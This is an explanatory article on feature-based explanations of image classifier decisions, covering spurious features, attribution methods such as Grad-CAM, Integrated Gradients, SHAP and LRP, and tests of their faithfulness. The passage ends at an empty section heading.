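# Feature-based explanations of image classifier decisions and the limits of interpretability

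## Image classifiers, features and kinds of explanation

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples and store the result in millions of numbers. Anyone with access to the network can read those numbers, but they are of little use for understanding why a particular picture got its label. A feature-based explanation is an attempt to identify the parts or properties of the image that led to the label.

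Researchers have never agreed on what counts as an explanation of a classifier's decision. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to review 617 conference papers on explaining machine-learning models, and only 11% formally defined what the explanation should achieve. Even without agreed definitions, 70.6% of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed had used feature attribution, which scores parts of the input by how much they contributed to the output, and the group reported 16 different techniques for it. Some of the confusion comes from the word "feature", which has at least three meanings. A photograph of a gull floating on a lake, which a classifier labels "waterbird", illustrates how they differ.

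### From pixels to probabilities

The classifier receives the photograph as a grid of numbers. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, becomes 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A feedforward classifier, the standard kind, passes these numbers through a series of layers, and each layer applies its own formula to the previous layer's output. Slightly simplified, the notation in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) is a₀ for the input, a₁ = f₁(a₀) for the first layer's output, a₂ = f₂(a₁) for the second's, and so on up to the classifier's output.

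Each layer of a network is made up of units. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a unit is a small filter that slides over the picture and gives a high number (its activation) wherever the patch beneath it fits a learned pattern. Bau, Zhu and colleagues analyzed the units of VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers followed by three that combine their results, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). They found that many of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched whole objects. Units that matched parts of objects were most common two layers earlier.

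The final layer produces one score per class. It multiplies each incoming activation by a weight and adds up the results, so the weights record how much each unit counts for each class. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) used these weights to rank units, and found for instance that units detecting dog faces and body fur were important for the class "Lakeland terrier". A last formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

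probability of a class = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all classes

If the gull photograph scores 4 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird", the probabilities are 98.2% and 1.8%. Scores of 104 and 100 would give the same probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. The classifier would also give a photograph of a lamp two probabilities that add up to 100%.

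Training adjusts the network's weights, which are useless for the task at first. The network processes labelled pictures and receives a penalty for each one, called the loss. This is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so it is about 0.02 if that probability was 98.2% and about 4 if it was 1.8%. Gradient descent calculates a small change to each weight that would lower the average loss, makes these changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The loss does not depend on which features the network uses, so the network can learn to rely on any pattern in the pixels that lowers it, whether it comes from a beak, feathers or the lake.

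Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied this by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds to make a dataset called Waterbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50, a widely used feedforward network, reached 97.3% average accuracy on new pictures but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, used the same type of network and got 93.6% on average and 74.9% on the worst group. The two averages are not comparable, since Sagawa and colleagues measured theirs on the mix of groups found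 in training. When Roder and Schweighofer left the mismatched pictures out of training altogether, accuracy on the worst group fell to 33.4%. Newer general-purpose models have the problem too. Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which was not trained on this dataset and was prompted to ignore the background, reached 70.6% on its worst group.

The background here is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A classifier that relies on a spurious feature is taking a shortcut. Average accuracy can hide the shortcut almost completely, which is one of the main reasons people want explanations.

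A feedforward classifier models p(class | image), the probability of each class given the picture. A generative classifier models p(image | class), the likelihood of the picture given each class, and picks the class that makes the picture most likely. Bayes' rule connects them: p(class | image) is proportional to p(image | class) times p(class), where p(class) is how common the class is. The two kinds of classifier differ in what the network models, not in the direction signals travel through it. The generative classifier in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) also takes in an image and passes it through layers, which were matched to those of a ResNet-50 wherever possible. Unlike the class probabilities from a feedforward classifier, its likelihoods need not add up to 1 across the classes, so they can all be low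 at once. In principle, a generative classifier trained on two kinds of bird can therefore rate a photo of a lamp as a poor fit for both.

### Three senses of "feature"

In the gull photograph, "the beak feature" could be any of these:

- the region of the beak, a patch of pixels at a certain place in this one picture;
- the property "has a beak", which a person can name and which holds of the gull wherever it sits in the frame;
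- an internal unit that responds to beaks, which is a piece of the network and is there whether or not anyone shows it a bird.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, criticize researchers for using "feature" to mean both components of a model and properties of its input. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a vehicle, the internal item that carries information, and its content, what the information is about. If a unit in a bird classifier represents the property "has a beak", the unit is the vehicle and the property is its content. The image region containing the beak is neither, since it is only where the property appears in one image.

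A finding from one kind of explanation does not carry over to the others. Suppose the pixels of the beak contributed heavily to the label. The network may have picked up the beak's shape, its yellow colour, or its sharp edge against the water, all of which are in the same region. The property "has a beak" cannot separate waterbirds from landbirds, because both have beaks, but "has a hooked beak" might.

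Names for internal units need similar care. Bau and colleagues compared each unit in their scene classifier with 1,825 visual concepts and named it after the best match. The name they gave unit 150, "airplane", is useful but approximate. The area where the unit was most active overlapped with actual airplanes by only 9.0% (the overlap divided by the combined area). But on pictures from a dataset the network wasn't trained on, a simple threshold on the unit's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

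Many single units respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have turned to directions, which are weighted combinations of many units. The word "feature" now covers these too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses it for any internal representation that corresponds to a concept people can interpret. Joshi and colleagues define features purely geometrically, so a feature in their sense may have no meaning that people can recognize.

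An experiment can tie an internal direction to a property. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found a direction that was active on blue feathers. When they turned it down while the network processed a picture of a blue jay, the label changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. This is better evidence than a resemblance between pictures, though it is only one example.

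### Three questions about one photograph

Someone who asks why a classifier labeled an image "waterbird" may want to know which parts of the image mattered, what change would have altered the label, or what steps the network took to compute it.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines attribution narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into contributions from each feature. For images, the result is usually an attribution map, which gives every pixel or region a score.

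A counterfactual explanation shows how changing the input would change the classifier's output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes the ideal one as changing the input as little as possible, though what counts as little depends on the distance measure. These explanations make the alternative outcome explicit, which suits the way people ask for explanations. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviewed over 250 publications, mainly from philosophy and psychology, and concluded that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. The questions "Why waterbird rather than landbird?" and "Why waterbird rather than lighthouse?" call for different answers, and the beak may be a good answer only to the second.

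An explanation of how a classifier gets from pixels to a label has to describe the intermediate steps in terms of units, directions and the connections between them.

A toy classifier shows how far apart these answers can be. Suppose that "waterbird" gets a lead over "landbird" of 3 points if there is a lake and 2 points if the bird is a gull, minus 1 point in every case. Four pictures then come out like this:

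| Picture | Lead of "waterbird" | Probability of "waterbird" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull on lake | 4 | 98% | waterbird |
| Sparrow on lake | 2 | 88% | waterbird |
| Gull in forest | 1 | 73% | waterbird |
| Sparrow in forest | −1 | 27% | landbird |

In the original photograph, the lake contributed 3 points and the gull 2, so the lake mattered most. Yet replacing the lake with a forest does not change the label, and neither does replacing the gull. The label changes only when both are replaced. Someone who knew only the results of these replacements could not tell that the lake counts for more than the gull.

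Neither answer determines which steps the network follows. One network might contain a lake unit with weight 3 and a gull unit with weight 2. Another might contain four units, one for each row of the table, with weights 4, 2, 1 and −1. The two give identical outputs on all four pictures, so nobody could tell them apart by swapping birds and backgrounds and checking the label. Many different procedures can carry out the same task, which Williams and colleagues cite as a common motive for studying the insides of networks. Knowing the steps can also leave the other questions unanswered. Someone who has found a lake unit in the network still has to check whether it was active on this photograph, and what else was.

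The kind of explanation that is useful depends on who is asking. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) discusses an old and probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones by the weather, because all the photographs of friendly tanks were taken on a sunny day. A map highlighting the clouds would be enough for an officer deciding whether to trust the system. According to Zednik, the engineers who have to repair it will normally need to know how it works inside.

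### Judging and sorting explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model does, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw this distinction for systems that process language, but it applies just as well to images. If a classifier labels a photo "gull" mostly because of the lake, a map that highlights the gull's beak is plausible but unfaithful. A map that highlights the lake may be faithful even though it looks like a mistake.

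Nobody can therefore check faithfulness by judging whether an explanation looks sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They are also wary of treating evidence that explanations help users as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its output.

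Faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation shorter than the full computation leaves something out. It is also hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers have to rely on indirect tests, which are based on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. A faithful explanation can still be useless. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a map that correctly marks a lesion the radiologist has already found in a mammogram, and so adds nothing to the diagnosis.

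Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one image ("the lake raised the score of this photograph"), while a global one concerns the whole model ("this classifier relies on backgrounds"). Moving from local to global explanations requires many images, because a faithful map of the gull photograph could highlight the lake even if the classifier relied on the bird in most other pictures. The accuracy figures for Waterbirds are evidence about the whole model and do not show how it reached its decision on any single picture.

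An explanation can be post-hoc, produced by a separate procedure after training, or built-in, supplied by the model's own design. Most attribution maps are post-hoc. Mackowiak and colleagues claim that their generative classifier has a built-in explanation because its latent space (the space of internal codes into which it maps images) shows the decision directly. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should face the same tests as a post-hoc method, even though a built-in explanation has no second procedure that could go wrong. Their example is attention, a component of many language models. Some researchers had treated attention weights as a ready-made explanation until later experiments cast doubt on this.

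## Importance scores for pixels and regions

In an attribution map, the features are pixels or regions, and each has an importance score. Methods define importance differently. Some measure how much the classifier's output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Others measure how far the output falls when a region is removed, and others divide the output among the pixels so that the shares add up to a fixed total.

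A classifier small enough to work out by hand shows how much this choice matters. Suppose that the gull photograph consists of only two patches, a for the bird and b for the water. Each has a value between 0 (black) and 1 (fully visible), and the score for "waterbird" is

f = a + b − ab

The score is 0 if both patches are black and 1 if at least one is fully visible. The bird and the water are therefore redundant evidence. In the original photograph, a = b = 1, so f = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

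### Sensitivity to a tiny change

The simplest importance score is the gradient, the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel:

importance of pixel i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

A colour image has three such derivatives per pixel, and their signs are hard to interpret. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that brightening a ball may raise the score for "ball" if the ball is white on a dark background, but lower it if the ball is dark on a white background. They got clearer maps from ordinary photographs by ignoring the signs.

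In the two-patch example, the derivative of the score is 1 − b with respect to a and 1 − a with respect to b. Both are 0 when a = b = 1, so the gradient map is blank, even though removing both patches would drop the score to 0. The gradient is correct, because dimming the bird slightly does not change the score while the water is fully visible.

Gradients can also vanish without any redundancy. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though x is the only input.

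Another problem is noise. Gradient maps of real photographs are often speckled, with bright pixels scattered all over the image. When Smilkov and colleagues changed a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly while the label stayed correct. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad = (1/n) × sum of the gradients at x + noise

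*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little improvement beyond 50 copies. These settings were chosen by eye. In the two-patch example, the derivative for the bird in a noisy copy is 1 − (1 + noise) = −noise, which averages out to 0. Some versions of SmoothGrad average the absolute values instead, which would give each patch a score of about 0.08 for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and twice that for twice the noise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the classifier, whereas the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed version.

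Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. The activations of each unit k in that layer form a grid, Aᵏ. Grad-CAM turns these grids into a map in two steps:

weight of unit k = average of ∂f/∂Aᵏ over all positions in the grid

map = ReLU(sum over all units of weight × Aᵏ)

The ReLU removes negative values, which probably belong to other classes. The grid in VGG-16 is only 14 by 14, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a typical photograph. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image makes Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs. In networks that average each grid and feed the results straight into the final layer, the method reduces to an older one, class activation mapping, which uses the final layer's weights. Grad-CAM also works in networks with more layers between the grids and the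 final layer.

It does not help when evidence is redundant. If two cells in a unit's grid contained a and b, both derivatives would be 0, so the unit's weight would be 0 and the map would be blank.

Giving each unit a single weight for the whole grid causes another kind of error, because later layers may use the unit's activation in one part of the image and not in another. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau built a VGG-like network in which the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The network still had the correct label among its top five predictions for 87.0% of test photographs. When it was given pictures with one object at the top and another at the bottom, Grad-CAM highlighted part of the bottom strip, where the map's Euclidean norm was about 22% of that of the whole map. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each activation by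 its own derivative instead of an average derivative, correctly gave the strip a score of 0.

### The effect of removal

Occlusion covers part of the image, runs the classifier again and records the drop in its output:

importance of a region = f(image) − f(image with the region covered)

Covering the bird with black leaves the score at 1 (f(1, 1) = f(0, 1) = 1), so the bird's importance is 0. The water's importance is 0 for the same reason. Covering both patches lowers the score by 1, so a cover large enough to hide both would reveal evidence that a smaller one misses.

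The user chooses the size of the cover and the distance between positions. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) moved a 29 × 29 pixel grey square across each photograph three pixels at a time. That makes 66 × 66 = 4,356 positions, each requiring another run of the classifier.

RISE hides many regions at once. It generates thousands of random masks and averages the classifier's output over the masks that leave a given pixel visible:

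importance of pixel i = sum of f(masked image) × maskᵢ ÷ (number of masks × probability that a pixel is visible)

Here maskᵢ is 1 if pixel i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. With two patches, each visible with probability one half, there are four equally likely masks, which give scores of 0, 1, 1 and 1. Both masks that show the bird give 1, so the bird's importance is 1, and so is the water's. A third patch with no effect on the classifier would get 0.75, the average over all masks, so a high importance is informative only in comparison with the rest of the map.

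LIME also hides random sets of regions, but then fits a simple formula to the results:

g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …

Each z is 1 if the region is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and each φ is the region's importance. The software first splits the image into irregular patches called superpixels. The default settings in Agarwal and Nguyen's experiments were 50 superpixels and 1,000 masked images, out of about 10¹⁵ possible combinations of visible and hidden superpixels. Masked images that are more similar to the original count more in the fit, and a penalty pushes small scores to 0.

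LIME's importance scores depend on how much each masked version counts. If all four masked versions of the two-patch photograph count equally, and there is no penalty, LIME gives each patch 0.5. If a version counts half as much for every patch it hides, each patch gets 1/3. If the completely black version does not count at all, each patch gets 0, because the classifier's score is 1 for all the remaining versions.

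### Dividing up the output

Other methods compare the image with a baseline, a reference input that is supposed to contain no evidence, and divide the difference in the classifier's score among the pixels. A method satisfies completeness if its importance scores add up to exactly f(image) − f(baseline). With a black baseline, the importance scores for the bird and the water must then add up to 1 − 0 = 1.

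Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, adds up the gradients while the image gradually fades in from the baseline x′:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′) and α going from 0 to 1

In the example, both patches have the value α at stage α. The derivative for the bird is 1 − α, which falls steadily from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5. The bird's score is therefore (1 − 0) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the water's score is the same. Both patches have nonzero scores because, early in the fade-in, neither is bright enough to make the other unnecessary.

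Computers approximate the integral with a finite number of steps, usually 20 to 300. With 20 steps, the formula in "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives each patch 0.475, so the total is 0.95 instead of 1. The paper recommends checking the total and adding steps if it falls short.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided between the bird and the water. If the bird appeared completely before the water began to appear, the bird would get 1 and the water 0, and if the water came first, the scores would be reversed. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the even fade-in by proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs with the same values.

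SHAP averages over different orders instead. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game:

φᵢ = average, over all orders of adding the regions, of the change in score when region i is added

Adding the bird first raises the score from f(0, 0) = 0 to f(1, 0) = 1. Adding it second leaves the score at 1, since f(0, 1) = f(1, 1) = 1. The bird's average contribution is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and the water's is the same.

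SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree in this example only by coincidence. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is 0. During the fade-in, the first input is always smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. SHAP gives each input half, because the output stays at 0 unless both inputs are above 0. Sundararajan and colleagues find it somewhat subjective to prefer one result to the other.

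An exact Shapley calculation needs the score for every combination of regions, which becomes infeasible above about 20 regions, so in practice software uses a sample. KernelSHAP fits the same kind of formula as LIME, but weights the masked images so that fitting all combinations would give the exact Shapley values. GradientSHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the data.

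Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, works backwards through the network. It treats the class score as an amount of "relevance" and passes it from each layer to the one before. Every unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

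Rᵢ = sum over j of (zᵢⱼ ÷ sum of all contributions to j) × Rⱼ

The contribution zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times the weight of its connection to j. Under this rule the total relevance stays the same in every layer, a property called conservation.

Suppose a network computes the product ab in one unit and then adds a, b and −ab. These three terms contribute 1, 1 and −1 to the score, and each receives relevance equal to its contribution. A common rule for products gives each factor half of the product's relevance, so each patch loses 0.5 and ends up with 0.5. But another network could compute the same score by adding a and b(1 − a). These terms contribute 1 and 0, so the bird receives all the relevance.

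The two networks give identical outputs for every possible picture. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed a similar pair and argue that importance should not depend on how a network is implemented. Their pair is also a counterexample to the claim in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that LRP's standard rules are independent of the implementation. The objection is strong if someone wants to know how the output depends on the pixels, but weaker if they want to know how one particular network arrived at its score. In the latter case, though, the result also depends on the rules the method's designers chose.

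Those rules vary in practice. If the contributions to a unit nearly cancel out, the division produces very large numbers, so many versions add a small constant ε to the denominator, and conservation then holds only approximately. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used ε = 1 in the final layer and a different rule in the convolutional layers. In the two-patch example, ε = 1 would halve every share and leave a total of 0.5.

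| Method | What the score measures | Bird | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad (signed), Grad-CAM | effect of a tiny change | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one patch at a time | drop in score when the patch turns black | 0 | 0 |
| RISE | average score while the patch is visible | 1 | 1 |
| LIME | slope of a formula fitted to masked images | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | share of the rise in score as the image fades in | 0.5 | 0.5 |
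| SHAP | average gain over all orders of adding patches | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LRP, network adding a, b and −ab | relevance passed back through the network | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LRP, network adding a and b(1 − a) | relevance passed back through the network | 1 | 0 |

The zeros from occlusion show that the classifier can do without the bird, but they don't mean that neither patch matters. The 0.5s from SHAP and Integrated Gradients divide credit between the two patches for jointly raising the score from 0 to 1. They don't mean that the score would halve without the bird.

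### Choosing a replacement for missing pixels

A classifier usually needs a value for every pixel, so "removing" a region means replacing its pixels with other values. Baselines have the same problem because they replace the whole image with other values instead of removing its content.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline because it contains no objects and most networks give it a score near zero. But Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between pixel and baseline, so a black pixel always scores 0 with a black baseline, even if it belongs to a crow that the classifier recognized by its colour. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) avoided this in its relevance maps by using the average colour of each image as the reference, but pixels of that colour then have the same problem.

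Changing the baseline can also change the total that the patches share. If the baseline in the two-patch example were a grey image with both patches at 0.5, its score would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. Integrated Gradients would then give each patch 0.125, a quarter of what it got with black. Averaging over many baselines avoids having to pick one colour, but it compares the image with typical images in the dataset instead.

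Agarwal and Nguyen compared several ways of erasing an object. They took 1,000 photographs of birds, replaced all the pixels of the bird, and checked how often a classifier still gave the correct label:

| Filling | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blur leaves a lot of evidence behind, and even a flat grey patch keeps the bird's outline. In a separate test on 2,000 photographs, the classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of about 32% when the entire image was blurred. However, a lower number in the table does not necessarily mean a better filling. Noise hid the bird best, but a bird-shaped patch of static is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the classifier may be reacting to the static.

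In one example, a classifier gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 83.2% for the correct class. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 39.1%. Greying out most of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.3%. Occlusion alone cannot establish whether this last drop occurred because the classifier relied heavily on the background or because the altered image was so unusual.

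Inpainting is meant to avoid this by having a generative model fill the gap with content that fits the surroundings, so that the result looks like an ordinary photograph. But the content that fits may be the thing someone wanted to remove. When the grey square covered only part of the freight car, the inpainting model completed the car. The drop in score then measures only what the hidden part added beyond what its surroundings already suggested. Inpainting models also make mistakes. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird and had the model fill in the background, it put feathers and beaks there.

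SHAP also requires a choice about how to handle missing regions. One version replaces them with baseline values, even if those values rarely occur alongside the visible regions. Another averages the classifier's score over images that match the visible regions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the results interventional and conditional values, respectively. The two agree in general only if the regions vary independently.

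The conditional version can give credit to regions that the classifier does not use. Suppose a classifier's score is 1 if the bird is present and 0 if it is absent, and that half of all images contain both bird and water while the other half contain neither. With both regions hidden, the expected score is 0.5. Revealing the water first raises it to 1, because water always appears with a bird, while revealing the water after the bird changes nothing. Conditional SHAP averages these two changes and gives the water (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, the same as the bird. The interventional version correctly gives the water 0, but it requires the classifier's score for a bird without water, a combination that never occurs in this example and is rare in Waterbirds.

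### Vision transformers and current methods

Most of these methods predate vision transformers, which now compete with convolutional networks. A standard vision transformer cuts the image into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Attention layers then repeatedly update each token with a weighted mixture of the others. In the original design, the label comes from an extra "class token" that collects information from the whole image.

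The gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP need only the network's outputs or derivatives, so they work on transformers without modification, but Grad-CAM also needs a grid. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) made one by arranging the tokens in the order of their squares. They had to take the tokens from just before the last attention step, because after it only the class token affects the score and the gradients for all other tokens are 0.

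This adaptation works better on some models than on others. On EfficientViT, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside a box around the object in 55% of images for the larger of two models. A random point would have done so in about 61%. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the lack of a final grid of activations. The earlier benchmark, by a partly overlapping group, found that the grid exists and has 7 by 7 cells. The group also found that its activations vary much less from place to place than in a comparable transformer, which is a better explanation because they measured it.

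Attention rollout makes a map out of a transformer's attention weights by combining them across layers:

R_L = ½ (A_L + I) R_(L−1)

A_L contains the attention weights of layer L. The identity matrix I represents the part of each token that the layer passes on unchanged. The map is the row of the final R that belongs to the class token. The formula contains no class score, so the map would be the same for "waterbird" and "landbird". *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) adds that a token can receive a lot of attention without being important for the final class, and that rollout leaves out the network's nonlinear steps.

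AttnLRP instead extends relevance propagation to attention. It splits relevance equally between the factors of a product, as in the two-patch example, and replaces the softmax inside each attention layer with a linear approximation. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* used a simpler variant that treats the attention weights as constants, because that variant conserved relevance much better on the paper's network.

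Newer transformers contain operations that AttnLRP has no rules for, such as merging neighbouring tokens. Nishankar and colleagues' HiLRP reduces these operations to four types (linear maps, products, normalization and reordering) and has one rule for each. The group found that without suitable rules, total relevance could shrink to exactly 0 or grow several times over as it passed back through the network. The brightest point in the maps was still on the object, so looking at them would not have revealed the error.

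Because a transformer can process any number of tokens, TIS can leave some out. This avoids having to choose a filling, but the network may never have been trained on incomplete images. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) lists TIS among recent methods for transformers, along with ViT-CX, which scores the effect of individual tokens on the output, and LeGrad, which uses gradients with respect to the attention weights. Methods that work with whole tokens usually produce blocky maps. To get finer ones, Schinagl and colleagues trained a second network to output a map in a single pass. They trained it to do well on two common tests of attribution maps, so good results on those tests are weaker evidence than for a method developed without them.

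The older methods remain in use. Nishankar and colleagues' August 2026 benchmark covers 13 methods. Eleven of them work on both convolutional networks and transformers, including the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion, RISE and LIME. The other two are attention rollout and AttnLRP. Grad-CAM may be popular partly because it is fast. It took an average of 0.027 seconds per image, compared with 0.48 for Integrated Gradients, 0.67 for RISE, 1.5 for LIME and 11 for occlusion.

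## Faithfulness: does the map reflect the model?

The two-patch classifier is small enough that anyone can check a map against its formula. Real networks are too large for that, so researchers alter the image, the network or the training data and see how the map or the output changes.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss a test called infidelity, which treats importance scores as predictions. If a region has a score of 0.5, removing it should lower the output by 0.5. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions:

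infidelity = average of (predicted drop − actual drop)²

The tester chooses which removals to average over, and this choice can change which map scores better, even when the classifier and the maps stay the same. In the two-patch photograph, occlusion gave both patches 0 and SHAP gave both 0.5. If the tester removes only one patch at a time, the output stays at 1, so occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and SHAP has 0.25. If the tester also removes both patches together, as often as each one alone, occlusion's infidelity rises to 0.33 and SHAP's falls to 0.17.

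Different tests can also disagree. Sufficiency measures how much of the output remains when only the selected regions are visible, and comprehensiveness measures how much the output falls when those regions are removed. An explanation that selects only the bird does perfectly on sufficiency, since the bird alone gives a score of 1, but fails on comprehensiveness, since the water alone also gives 1. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order to the others. They argue that anyone who picks a test must justify the choice by what the explanation is for.

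### Randomizing the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that, at a minimum, a map that explains a trained network should change if random numbers replace the network's learned weights. They randomized the weights layer by layer, starting with the final layer, until no learned weights remained, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorized over 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

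Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation did badly, with maps that stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. This variant of the gradient discards negative values each time it passes back through a ReLU, which gives clean, attractive outlines. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple formula that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

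The Integrated Gradients maps of the trained and randomized networks remained similar when the signs of the scores were removed, and a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization. When the signs were kept, the correlation between the maps dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Integrated Gradients multiplies each averaged gradient by the difference between pixel and baseline, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the gradients are. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights.

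Two groups have since criticized the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that its outcome depends on the task. An image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. An untrained network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should also use the digit. The two networks' maps would then match even if the method worked perfectly.

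Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from an untrained network's. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The untrained network's maps highlighted both, while the trained network's maps highlighted the espresso. This held for both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient. The comparison was visual, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation's maps never depend on the network.

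Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with how the test compares maps. It often uses structural similarity (SSIM), which depends on how the values in two maps vary together. Random static does not vary together with anything, so a program that ignored both the image and the network and drew new static each time would get close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be partly why they do well.

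Their second objection is that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only part of the network is randomized. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random weights above them can't make the output depend on it, so the map should give the lake surface a value of 0 both before and after. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones.

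This second objection does not defend guided backpropagation, whose maps stay the same in a completely random network, although Yona and Greenfeld's objection might. The test is still good at detecting methods that leave out the decision altogether. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) reports that maps built only from a layer's activations barely changed when the part of the network that turns activations into class scores was randomized. Such maps cannot explain why the network chose one class rather than another. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a map is faithful, because random noise passes too.

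### Deleting and inserting pixels

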